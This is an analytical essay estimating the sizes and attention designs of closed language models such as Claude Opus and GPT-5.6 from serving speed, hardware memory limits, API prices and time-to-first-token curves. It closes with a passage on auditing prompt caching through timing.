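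This favours active parameters, but only weakly, because all three models have between 32 and 37 billion of them, too narrow a range to show how speed changes with size. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model, extends the range a little. It ran on Vertex at about 70 tokens per second, or 4.9 trillion bytes per second at FP8. An Opus with 100 billion active parameters would still be larger than any of the reference models.

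The comparison method would be right if arithmetic, which depends on active parameters, limited the speed, and if the service gave each chip the same number of requests whatever the model. On H100s, the Vertex rate corresponds to about 230 requests per chip. But even with no parameters in its memory, an H100 could hold the KV caches of 230 DeepSeek conversations only if each were shorter than about 5,000 tokens. Conversations with Opus are probably much longer, since about 99 percent of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers exchange with Opus 4.8 are input.

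When conversations are long, the time needed to read memory limits speed, and speed can stop depending on model size. At 43 tokens per second and one token per pass, Opus takes 23 milliseconds per pass. That is about the time a GB200 needs to read its whole memory, and so close to the slowest speed that makes economic sense. If a company fills its chips with parameters and KV caches and reads everything once per pass, a model with 5 trillion parameters runs at the same speed as one with 500 billion but occupies ten times as many chips. On this account, Opus's speed shows that the company runs it at the slow, low-cost end of the range. The open-weight models, at 5 to 9 milliseconds per token, are far from that end, so the difference in speed would reflect how the models are served as much as how large they are.

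Communication between chips also distorts the ratio. By Erdil's formula, it takes about 4.8 milliseconds of each pass for a 61-layer model like DeepSeek's on a 72-chip rack, and DeepSeek V3.1 takes only 8.5 milliseconds per token on Vertex. If both models ran on such racks and had the same number of layers, subtracting communication would leave 3.7 milliseconds for DeepSeek and 18.5 for Opus. The ratio of those times would imply about 180 billion active parameters for Opus. Erdil's square-root law for dense models gives about 270 billion from the two models' unadjusted speeds.

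### How much of the speed the company chooses

Anthropic's fast mode served the same Opus 4.6 at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, or about 108 tokens per second. Applying the comparison method to that speed would give an estimate of only about 40 billion active parameters.

The size estimate also depends on the reference model's serving settings. SemiAnalysis measured DeepSeek R1 on a GB300 rack at speeds from 95 to 240 tokens per second, depending on the setting. Using the slowest speed as the reference would give an estimate of about 80 billion active parameters for Opus, while using the fastest would give about 210 billion.

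Multi-token prediction can distort the ratio just as much. DeepSeek's and GLM's models both support it, but a host may not turn it on. If Vertex got three tokens per pass from Opus and one from the open models, Opus would have about 300 billion active parameters, but if it got one from Opus and three from the open models, Opus would have about 33 billion. An outsider can look for multi-token prediction or speculative decoding by timing predictable text, such as a passage the model has to copy, because both speed up that kind of text the most.

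Vertex may also run Claude on Google's TPUs and the open-weight models on NVIDIA chips, in which case the ratio reflects differences between the chips as well as the models.

People who use the method reasonably reply that, on one cloud service, the same engineers run every model with much the same software, want low costs from all of them, and tend to split each model across several chips in similar ways. Any gain that applies equally to Opus and to the open-weight models cancels out of the ratio. One commentator who guessed that Opus has 50 to 100 billion active parameters said this could be off by a factor of two, but not ten.

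Using a single service removes some of the uncertainty, because speeds from different hosts are even harder to compare. But the batch size can still vary. Anthropic offers fast mode for Fable 5.2 both directly and through Google Cloud, so one host can run the same model at two speeds. The calculations above put Opus at about 33 to 300 billion active parameters, so an uncertainty of a factor of three in each direction is more realistic than a factor of two.

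The dispute over what sets the speed matters less for the estimate of total parameters. If speed follows total size, the reading rates in the last column of the table imply 1.1 to 2.5 trillion bytes for Opus, or about 1 to 2.5 trillion parameters at FP8. That is close to the post's range of 1 to 3 trillion because both estimates assume that Opus resembles the open-weight models. If Opus has much lower sparsity, the two estimates diverge.

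### Fitting the model into memory

Vladimir Nesov, a forecaster who writes on LessWrong, estimates model size from the hardware, without using measured speeds. The central claim of *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031* (2026) is that a model has to fit in the memory of the scale-up system that serves it, or of a few such systems in a row. Memory therefore limits the total parameters of any model that a company can serve at a reasonable speed and cost, and the memory of each system is public.

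This is because engineers normally put the different experts in a mixture-of-experts model on different chips, as Pope explains in the lecture published by Patel. The router may send a token from any chip to any other, so every chip needs a fast link to all the rest. Inside a rack, NVIDIA's switches provide those links. Connections between racks are about eight times slower, and a layer split across two racks would send half its traffic over them. Pope concludes that computing cost limits a model's active parameters, and the size of the scale-up system limits its total parameters.

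Layers are easier to separate than experts, because each layer passes only one set of numbers per token to the next. A company can put the early layers on one rack and the later ones on another, which is called a pipeline. This makes room for a larger model but does not speed up any one answer, because the next token can't start until the previous one has been through every rack.

Parameters also can't take up all the memory, because the KV caches need space. Nesov allows parameters half of it. The chips read everything in memory once per pass, so if parameters fill a share *s* of the memory, the chips read 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) bytes in total for every byte of KV cache. Serving therefore costs twice as much as reading the KV caches alone when parameters fill half the memory, and five times as much when they fill 80 percent. The savings from going below half are small, since serving costs 1.33 times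 as much even when parameters fill only a quarter.

Nesov then calculates how long a pipeline can be. A request passing through *N* systems waits while each one reads its parameters, which takes half of a full memory read every time. Each system has to read KV caches only for the requests passing through it at that moment, or one in *N*. Over the whole pipeline this adds another half of a full read:

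> time per pass = (*N* + 1) ÷ 2 × time to read one system's memory

Nesov's target of 80 tokens per second, with multi-token prediction producing three tokens per pass, allows 37.5 milliseconds per pass. A GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds to read its memory. Two racks need 36 milliseconds, and three would need 48, which exceeds the limit. The same calculation for other NVIDIA systems gives the limits below. Nesov assigns each system to the year after its release to give companies time to install enough of them.

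| System | Year | Memory | Time to read it | Systems in the pipeline | Largest model at FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |

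At FP8 each limit is half as large. Networking delays would lower them further, and Nesov expects a service designed for 80 tokens per second to deliver perhaps 60.

The jump between 2024 and 2025 may explain why developers released few models much larger than GPT-4 for about three years. GPT-4 was rumoured to have more than a trillion parameters. In the lecture, Patel suggests that developers were waiting for racks with enough memory. Pope agrees that larger systems are "a huge unlock" but points out that Google had them long before NVIDIA's customers did.

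### Nesov's sizes for Mythos 5 and Opus

These limits are ceilings, and a model can be much smaller. To estimate the size itself, Nesov adds a second argument about training. For a given training budget, some combination of model size and training data gives the best result. At a sparsity of 8, Nesov puts the best combination at about 120 training tokens per active parameter. Pretraining takes roughly six FLOPs per active parameter per token, so:

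> training compute = 6 × active parameters × (120 × active parameters)
>
> active parameters = √(training compute ÷ 720)

For the largest models of 2026, Nesov assumes a pretraining run of three months on 200,000 H100s, or an equivalent number of Amazon's chips, at 40 percent of their rated speed. That comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, from which the formula gives 1.3 trillion active parameters. At a sparsity of 8, the model has about 10 trillion total parameters, which fill half of a GB300 rack at FP8. Nesov thinks Mythos 5, which Anthropic ranks above its Opus models, is probably a model of this kind.

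Nesov guesses that Opus 4.x, the series from Opus 4.0 to 4.8, has 650 billion active and 3 trillion total parameters. The active figure assumes that Anthropic pretrained Opus 4 on about 50,000 H100s, a quarter of the computing power assumed for Mythos 5. Active size grows with the square root of compute, so Opus 4 has half as many active parameters as Mythos 5. The total is based on the memory of Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra, a 64-chip system with 6 trillion bytes. Reading all of that memory takes 33 milliseconds, which is too long to add a second system to the pipeline, so the model has to fit in half of one system. At FP8, that half holds 3 trillion parameters, which gives a sparsity (the ratio of total to active parameters) of about 4.6.

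That sparsity is much lower than the 10 to 30 the comparison method assumes. Nesov argues that Chinese developers chose high sparsity because they lacked the compute to train models with more active parameters, or could not afford to serve them. With enough compute, they could have built a better model with the same total and more active parameters. Anthropic had more compute, so it had less reason to copy their designs. The difference in sparsity also explains why the two methods' estimates of active parameters differ by a factor of 6.5 while both allow a total of 3 trillion.

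The measured speed of Opus does not settle the disagreement. A Trainium 2 Ultra running at its rated speed would need about 6 milliseconds for the arithmetic of a model with 650 billion active parameters and 400 requests in the batch. Reading all of the Ultra's memory takes 33 milliseconds. If each pass produced three tokens and the chips read memory at 70 percent of their rated bandwidth, each user would get about 64 tokens per second. A model of that size could therefore easily reach the 43 tokens per second measured on Vertex.

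### What the guesses assume about chips and dates

Nesov inferred the figure of 50,000 H100s. Anthropic announced in December 2024 that a planned group of Amazon data centres would have five times the computing power it had used to train its current generation of leading models. Nesov assumes the plan was for 400,000 Trainium 2 chips, equal to about 250,000 H100s, and divides by five. But Opus 4 was not out yet, so "current generation" could have meant Opus 3. After Anthropic's disclosure about training compute in December 2026, Nesov lowered the estimate of active parameters to about 450 billion, in a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

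The choice of chip matters even more for the total. At FP8, the half-of-memory rule gives 3 trillion parameters for Trainium 2 Ultra, about 0.55 trillion for a server with eight H200s, and 4 trillion for a pod of Google's Trillium TPUs, which has 8 trillion bytes of memory. Even the smallest pod of Google's newer Ironwood TPUs, with 256 chips, has about 50 trillion bytes, which would allow 25 trillion parameters. Anthropic uses chips from several suppliers, so anyone estimating the size of one of its models has to judge which system its designers had in mind when they chose that size, perhaps a year before release.

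Nesov's account of Opus depends on those dates. Amazon was still installing Trainium 2 Ultra systems during 2025, so Opus 4.0 and 4.1 would have run on unsuitable hardware, which made them slow and expensive. By the time Opus 4.5 appeared, there were enough of the new systems to serve a model of the same shape faster and at a third of the price. A smaller model would also explain why Opus 4.5 was faster and cheaper, and some commentators think Anthropic made one by distilling Opus 4.1. Anthropic also changed the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with Opus 4.7. That is some evidence that the model was newly trained, though Nesov thinks developers could adapt an old model to a new tokenizer.

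The training formula applies to fewer models than the memory limit does. Nesov uses it only for models that were their company's largest when trained, such as Opus 4 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 came out after a larger model existed, and Nesov thinks Anthropic probably distilled it and trained it for longer than its size would normally justify. If so, the formula would overestimate its size.

A company can break the memory rule, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek V3. Its chips came in servers of eight with 0.64 trillion bytes of memory, and at FP8 the model is too large for one server. For decode, DeepSeek spread the model over at least 40 servers, or 320 chips, and split the experts of each layer between them. Nesov replies that this works but wastes capacity, and that the waste grows with the number of active parameters because the chips have to send more data for each token. The rule still gives a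 size close to the real one, since two such servers in a pipeline would allow about 640 billion parameters at FP8 and DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion.

The same method gives very different sizes for GPT-5 depending on the assumed hardware. In 2025 Nesov guessed 1 to 2 trillion total parameters, assuming OpenAI would serve the model on H200s. In 2026 Nesov lowered this to between 300 and 900 billion, because OpenAI was short of chips and its main model had to run on everything it had, including H100s and older servers. A critic replied that OpenAI could have predicted demand and reserved its newer B200 servers for GPT-5, and estimated about 2 trillion parameters from the 1.5 trillion bytes of memory in eight B200s.

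## Estimating size from list prices

A model's list price and speed together constrain its size more than speed alone does. Unless a company sells at a loss, the chip time for each token has to cost less than the customer pays, and at any given speed a larger model needs more chip time. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an Epoch AI newsletter, gives the best-known estimates of this kind, for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of late 2024.

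### Erdil's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Erdil compared the prices and speeds of later models on short prompts with those of the original GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters and cost $60 per million output tokens. The last column below shows how many tokens per second an H200 would have to generate for output revenue to cover its cost, which Erdil assumed to be $3 an hour.

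| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Break-even tokens per second for each H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to 55 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | 56 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100 to 150 | 83 |

GPT-4o was both faster and cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo. A smaller batch could explain the speed but not the lower price, so Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was probably a much smaller model than GPT-4.

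The memory equation shows why the speed suggests a smaller model. At 100 tokens per second and one token per pass, the chips have 10 milliseconds to fetch the parameters. Fetching 1.8 trillion parameters at FP8 in that time takes at least 38 H200s, compared with five for a model an eighth of that size, before allowing any time for KV caches or communication.

To estimate cost, Erdil used Epoch AI's model of serving economics to draw Pareto frontiers for GPT-4 on H200s and for several hypothetical scaled-down copies of it. Each frontier gives the lowest cost per token at each speed. Which copy matches GPT-4o's speed and price depends on the markup. If OpenAI charged exactly what GPT-4o cost to serve, GPT-4o would be the largest copy that could reach 100 tokens per second for $10 per million tokens. If OpenAI charged four times its cost, GPT-4o would be the largest copy that could do so for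 $2.50, which is a smaller model.

Erdil allowed for a plausible markup, without giving a number for it, and estimated that GPT-4o is about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, or roughly 200 billion parameters. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 2, so the true figure could be between 100 and 400 billion. The estimate also relies on GPT-4's reported size being accurate, and it assumes that GPT-4o is a scaled-down GPT-4 with the same proportions.

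The assumed markup affects the estimate even more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erdil thought that a very well optimised service might just break even at 60 tokens per second and $15 per million output tokens on a model as large as the original GPT-4, so price and speed alone allow up to 1.8 trillion parameters. He guessed 400 billion, mostly because he assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, but also because Sonnet slowed down little even with 100,000 tokens of context.

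Scaling GPT-4's size by output price gives similar answers without modeling the hardware: 300 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 450 billion for Sonnet. But the result depends on which price the estimator uses. GPT-5 launched at $1.25 for input and $10 for output, compared with $30 and $60 for GPT-4. Scaling by output price gives 300 billion parameters for GPT-5, while scaling by input price gives 75 billion.

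Erdil had separate evidence that small models could be this good. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2, already scored better overall than the original GPT-4. This makes a 200-billion-parameter GPT-4o believable, but it doesn't show whether the size is 200 billion rather than 100 or 400 billion.

### What hosts charge for models of known size

Open-weight models offer a way to check the markup, because their sizes are public and many hosts compete to serve them. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, collects their prices. It uses Artificial Analysis data from the turn of 2025 and blends the prices at three input tokens for every output token.

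The same model often cost ten times as much at one host as at another:

| Model | Cheapest host | Median host | Most expensive host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.20 | $0.70 | $2.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.90 | $3.50 | $9.50 |

An outsider who didn't know the sizes could easily conclude that the 70B model at an expensive host was three times as large as the 405B model at a cheap one. The price difference may come partly from speed, reliability, cheaper chips or better software, and partly from customers who buy through a cloud company they already use. MIRI offers these only as hypotheses. In a brief look at speed, the cheaper hosts were slower for some models, as theory predicts, but not for others.

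Size predicts price much better within a single host than across hosts. On Deep Infra, a low-cost host, a straight line fitted to price against size explained 90 percent of the variation in price among dense models. Even there, models with about 70 billion parameters cost from $0.20 to $0.36. Amazon Bedrock charged $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size.

Scher then looked at the cheapest host for each dense model, on the theory that competition pushes the lowest price towards cost. Those prices fit a simple line:

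> lowest price per million tokens ≈ $0.03 + $0.02 for every 10 billion parameters

Reading the line from price to size gives the largest dense model that providers could serve at a given price without losing money. That is 2.8 trillion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a blended price of $6.00, and 2 trillion for GPT-4o, at $4.38. Scher treated these as upper limits and expected the real models to be smaller.

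The line also gives a check on Erdil's estimates. It implies that the cheapest host would charge about $0.43 for a dense model with 200 billion parameters and $0.83 for one with 400 billion. If Erdil's sizes for GPT-4o and Sonnet were right, OpenAI was charging roughly ten times the going rate for an open model of the same size, and Anthropic roughly seven times. Part of that premium could pay for speed, since cheap hosts have less reason to run the small batches that make responses faster.

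The lowest price is an uncertain guide to cost. Some hosts may sell at a loss to win customers, which would make the upper limits too high. Others may make large profits even at low prices. DeepSeek was among the cheapest hosts of its own models, and in early 2025 it calculated that its theoretical revenue at full list prices was more than six times its computing cost.

For GPT-4, Scher compared the original blended price of $37.50 with what a model of its rumoured design would cost at different hosts. GPT-4's price was 18 times the cost estimated from the cheapest hosts' prices, 4.5 times the estimate from Together AI's prices and 2 times the estimate from Microsoft Azure's. The markup varies ninefold with the choice of benchmark, and Scher settled on a range of 1 to 10 times cost.

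Mixture-of-experts models add another ambiguity because the line is based on dense models. Of the five such models Scher had prices for, three cost about as much as a dense model somewhere between their active and total sizes, and two cost more than a dense model of their total size. One host sold DeepSeek V3 at $0.25, which Scher left out of the comparison because the host served it at FP8. On the line, that price corresponds to about 110 billion parameters, but DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active and 671 billion in total. A size inferred from price may therefore match neither the active nor the total parameter count.

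### A regression from price to size

In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti used a regression to estimate the parameter counts of closed models from their input prices. They started with about 276 models listed on the website LLM Stats as of 20 April 2026 and fitted the regression to those with published sizes. They preferred input prices because output prices for reasoning models seemed to depend more on business decisions.

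They fitted a power law, in which price rises as some fixed power of size. Over the whole sample it explained 46 percent of the variation. Separate fits explained 53 percent for 2024, 45 percent for 2025 and 58 percent for 2026. They then used the fit for each year to estimate the sizes of closed models released that year:

| Model | Input price | Estimated parameters | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
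| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.2 to 12 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | $21.00 | 145,000 trillion | 20,000 to 1,000,000 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5 to 38 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | $3.00 | 17 trillion | 5 to 54 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |

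Premoli and colleagues reject the figure for GPT-5.2 Pro because no model in their data was nearly as expensive. Several of the other estimates are also implausible. Those for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 exceed 20 to 27 trillion parameters, which Nesov calculated to be the most that NVIDIA's 2025 and 2026 racks could serve at a reasonable speed. The speed and memory methods put Opus at 1 to 3 trillion.

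The predictions for 2026 all follow one formula:

> parameters in trillions ≈ 1.84 × (input price in dollars)²

Because the formula squares the price, it is very sensitive to markups. If Anthropic's markup on Opus were four times the markup on the models used for the fit, the formula would overestimate Opus's size 16-fold. With a price of $1.25 instead of $5, the formula gives 2.9 trillion parameters, which agrees with the other methods. An ordinary difference in margins is therefore enough to produce the error, though this doesn't prove that the markup was four times as high.

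The direction of the fit also inflates the estimates. Premoli and colleagues fitted price as a function of size and then solved the equation for size. With data this scattered, fitting size as a function of price gives a different curve, which is better for estimating size from price. For 2026, that curve would have an exponent of about 1.2 instead of 2, so doubling the price would raise the estimated size 2.2-fold instead of fourfold.

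The exponent also changes from year to year. In the 2025 fit, size grows with roughly the cube of price, which would give Opus 4.5, released at $5 in November 2025, about 1,800 trillion parameters. Opus 4.6 came out at the same price less than three months later, and the 2026 fit gives it 46 trillion.

### Compute cost and price for Qwen3-Coder

Even in a competitive market, the price of a token can be far above the cost of the arithmetic behind it. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 480 billion total and 35 billion active parameters. In 2025 Deep Infra served it at FP8 for $0.40 per million input tokens. At two FLOPs per active parameter for each token, the cost on H100s running at half their rated speed is:

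> 35 billion × 2 × 1 million tokens = 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs
>
> 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second = 70 seconds
>
> 70 seconds × $2 per hour ≈ $0.04

The price was ten times the estimated cost of $0.04. Some of the gap is probably idle time. If the chips were busy only a quarter of the time, the cost would be $0.16. The calculation also leaves out attention arithmetic, staff and profit.

An outsider who assumed that Deep Infra's price for Qwen3-Coder equaled its compute cost would estimate that the model had 350 billion active parameters. Dividing a closed model's price by 10 would correct this overestimate only if the company's idle time and profit were similar to Deep Infra's. Opus 4.5 costs $5 per million input tokens, which implies about 450 billion active parameters if the price is 10 times the compute cost, 1.5 trillion if it is 3 times, and 225 billion if it is 20 times.

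### The same model at different prices

Companies also reprice models without changing them. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80 percent, to $2 for input and $8 for output. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, credited improvements to the software that serves the model and described it as the "Same exact model—just cheaper." Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, who said the company had not lowered the model's precision and would have given a changed model a new name.

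In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model of that generation, by 80 percent as well, from $1 to $0.20 for input. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the lower price to greater efficiency. The price cut lowers the 2026 regression's estimate of Luna's size from 1.8 trillion parameters to about 70 billion.

According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), better low-level code reduced serving costs by 20 percent, and better speculative decoding made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. Together these would lower the cost by about 30 percent, much less than the 80 percent price cut. Better distribution of requests among chips also cut costs "dramatically", but OpenAI gave no figure. The rest of the price cut could have come from that, from other savings or from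 a thinner margin.

Prices can also rise because a model is better. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small model that Anthropic launched in late 2024, cost four times as much as Claude 3 Haiku. As Willison recorded, Anthropic said it had raised the price "to reflect its increase in intelligence", though its costs may also have been higher. A month later it cut the price by 20 percent. Willison notes in *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%* that customers could still pay the old price for a version of the same model that ran up to 60 percent faster on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips.

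Customers of some expensive products are paying for extra computation rather than a larger model. OpenAI charged ten times as much for o3-pro as for o3 and said that o3-pro uses more compute. GPT-5.2 Pro cost 12 times as much as GPT-5.2, so it may have been the same kind of product. If so, its price was almost no use for estimating its size, and adding more expensive models to the regression would not have fixed the estimate.

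### The Opus price cut

In November 2025 Anthropic replaced Opus 4.1, which cost $15 for input and $75 for output, with Opus 4.5, which cost $5 and $25. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presented the new price as a way to reach more customers and gave no technical reason for it.

Some commentators attribute the price cut to a smaller model, while Nesov attributes it to the arrival of enough Trainium 2 Ultra systems. The Decoder attributes it to growing price pressure in the market. In that case, Anthropic could have cut the price without a smaller model or cheaper serving if its margin was large enough.

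Any of these explanations could account for a threefold price cut. OpenAI cut the prices of o3 and Luna fivefold without changing either model. New hardware can also reduce serving costs by more than threefold. In SemiAnalysis's tests, DeepSeek R1 cost at least seven times as much per token on H100s as on GB200 racks.

The history of Opus prices also makes it hard to infer a change in size from the cut. Anthropic charged $15 and $75 for Opus 3, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which it released over more than a year. The next price lasted from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, through a new tokenizer and large gains in ability. Anthropic seems to set a price for the tier and keep it as the models change. A cut may therefore reflect savings that built up over several models, and its timing is weak evidence of when they arose.

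Opus 4.5 should be faster whether it is a smaller model or runs on newer chips, so its speed can't show which explanation is right. The amount of obscure text each model has memorised would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the chips, though differences in training could also affect it.

### What price changes within one company show

A single company's prices remain useful for ranking its models by size. Its models usually share hardware and software, and Deep Infra's prices show how closely price can track size when one seller sets them all. The ranking is most reliable for standard models on sale at the same time, because prices from different years also reflect changes in chips and competition.

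Changes in price and speed together are more informative than either alone. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs $4 for input and $20 for output, 20 percent less than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it also generates responses over 30 percent faster. Anthropic could have gained that speed by using smaller batches, but its cost per token would have risen. On the slow half of SemiAnalysis's curve for DeepSeek R1, a 30 percent increase in speed raises the cost per token by roughly 50 percent. If the same tradeoff applied to Opus, the ratio of price to cost would have fallen by almost half. A smaller model, better chips or better software is a more plausible explanation, though we can't tell which from price and speed.

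Price ratios between tiers can also be compared with other size estimates. Mythos 5 costs $10 for input and $50 for output, twice as much as Opus 4.8. Nesov guesses that Mythos 5 has twice as many active parameters as Opus 4.8 and about three times as many in total. The price ratio matches the ratio of active parameters, which determine how much arithmetic is needed to process input. But Anthropic priced the earlier Mythos Preview at $25 and $125, five times as much as Opus, so the same comparison a few months earlier would have suggested a much larger difference in size.

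## Inferring architecture from response delay and price structure

A model's speed and price at any one moment are mostly evidence about its size, but the way they change as prompts get longer is evidence about its architecture, especially its attention, which relates each token to earlier ones.

In full attention, a model compares every token with every token before it. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons and a prompt of 2,000 tokens needs about 2 million, so doubling the prompt quadruples this work. The work of multiplying tokens by the parameters only doubles. Prefill time for a model that uses full attention should therefore have one part that grows with prompt length and another that grows with the square of that length.

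Developers have several ways to shrink the squared part. Sliding-window attention, which OpenAI used in its open-weight gpt-oss models, compares each token only with a fixed number of recent ones. Sparse attention compares each token with selected tokens from the whole prompt. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size running summary of the prompt. Some models mix these with full attention. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 have three linear layers for every full one, which cuts the squared part to a quarter.

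### Epoch AI's timing experiment

In 2026 Epoch AI timed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 on prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, to see whether their delays curved upwards with prompt length. It ran the experiment because the two companies price long prompts differently. OpenAI charges double for input and 1.5 times as much for output once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's larger models cost the same per token at any length up to a million.

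Epoch AI built each prompt from four parts: a fixed opening of about 2,050 tokens, a 16-digit number that changed with every request, a long stretch of text from Project Gutenberg, and an instruction to reply with the word "OK". The changing number prevented the service from reusing earlier work on anything after it. Epoch AI turned reasoning off and measured the time until the first text arrived, so most of the delay on a long prompt was prefill.

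The services cached the fixed opening of the prompts, as Epoch AI intended. In early runs without caching, Claude's delays varied widely between prompts of the same length. With the shared opening, the typical deviation for Sonnet 5 at 250,000 tokens fell from 0.35 to 0.11 seconds. Epoch AI suspects that a cached opening steers requests to the same data centre or group of machines, but has no proof.

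A busy hour could still have distorted the comparison if the long prompts had all gone out together. Epoch AI therefore sent requests in blocks. Each block had one request at every length, in random order, and the analysis gave each block its own adjustment for how slow the service was at the time. Epoch AI then fitted this curve, with the length *x* in millions of tokens:

> TTFT = fixed delay + *b* × *x* + *c* × *x*²

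If *c* is zero, the curve is a straight line. For Sol at 850,000 tokens, the fitted curve gives about 18 seconds, with 0.6 seconds from the fixed delay, 9.8 from the linear term and 7.5 from the squared term.

Queues and slow routes can only add to a delay, so the errors are lopsided, and a few very slow requests could distort the fitted curve. Epoch AI therefore fitted the curve three times with different assumptions about this noise. The main fit uses a Student-t distribution, which allows for occasional extreme values and so gives them less influence. The second, stochastic-frontier regression, assumes that every request has some extra delay on top of ordinary error and estimates the curve without that delay. The third, a "spike-plus-contention" model, assumes that only some requests have extra delay. All three fits showed similar curvature in the GPT models and little or none in Claude.

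| Model | Requests | *b* | *c*, with 95% range | Delay added by 10,000 more tokens, at 100,000 | The same, at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 5.5 | 8.0 (6.8 to 9.1) | 0.071 s | 0.216 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 11.6 | 10.4 (9.0 to 13.0) | 0.136 s | 0.324 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | 13.1 | −0.2 (−1.2 to 1.3) | 0.129 s | 0.129 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 20.4 | 1.6 (−6.3 to 9.7) | 0.218 s | 0.218 s |

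The Claude figures in the last two columns come from straight-line fits. A straight line is justified for Sonnet 5, because its range for *c* is narrow and centred near zero. The range for Opus 5 includes both zero and Terra's value of 8.0, so these 48 requests can't rule out that Opus curves as much as Terra. Epoch AI's main text groups Opus with Sonnet as close to linear, but its appendix calls the Opus result inconclusive, which is the better description.

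Epoch AI later timed newer OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra has a *c* of 11.6, with a range of 8.6 to 16.2. GPT-6 Sol's curve is almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but GPT-6.1 Sol's *c* is 4.8, 59 percent below GPT-6 Sol's. GPT-6.1 Sol is about a second slower than GPT-6 Sol at 50,000 tokens and about two seconds faster at 850,000.

### From the curve to an architecture

The simplest explanation for these results is that the GPT models use much more full attention than Sonnet 5. The squared part made up 42 percent of Sol's delay at 850,000 tokens, although Pope leaves it out of his cost equations because he thinks it becomes noticeable only at millions of tokens.

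But the GPT curves also bend less than they would if every layer used full attention. Llama 3 70B, which does use full attention in every layer, needs 140 billion FLOPs to multiply one token by its parameters and about 2.6 million to compare that token with one earlier token. In prefill, the two kinds of work would be equal for a prompt of about 107,000 tokens. The corresponding length for the GPT models is *b*/*c*, which is 1.1 million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 700,000 for Terra. If the chips do both kinds of work equally fast, these models do far less attention work relative to their parameters than Llama does. OpenAI may use full attention in only some layers, as Moonshot and Alibaba do.

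Other causes could bend the curve. A company might send very long prompts to separate, slower servers, and Epoch AI's formula has no term for a sudden jump, so the jump would appear as curvature in the fit. Conversely, if Anthropic assigned more chips to longer prompts, a model with full attention could produce a nearly straight line.

The change in GPT-6.1 Sol is harder to explain by hardware alone, because faster chips would shrink the linear and squared parts of the delay together. Epoch AI's fitted delays imply that the linear part rose slightly, from about 10 to about 12 seconds per million tokens, while the squared part more than halved. A new attention design would produce this pattern.

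None of this gives the model's size. A model with twice the active parameters, running on twice as many chips, could produce the same delays. Opus 5 takes longer per token than Sonnet 5, which could be because it is larger or because Anthropic gives each Opus request fewer chips. The number of chips cancels out in the ratio of *b* to *c*, but that ratio measures only how much parameter work a model does compared with attention work, so a small model and a large one can have the same ratio.

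### What cache timing revealed about an embedding model

Timing can also answer a yes-or-no question about design. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024 to find out which ones reused work from earlier prompts. Their prompts were strings of 5,000 random letters, which no other customer was likely to have sent. They sent each prompt up to 25 times to get it cached, then sent a new prompt with the same first 95 percent and a different ending, and measured the time to the first token. They compared 250 of these timings with 250 for completely new prompts. If the provider had no cache, the two sets should have been similar.

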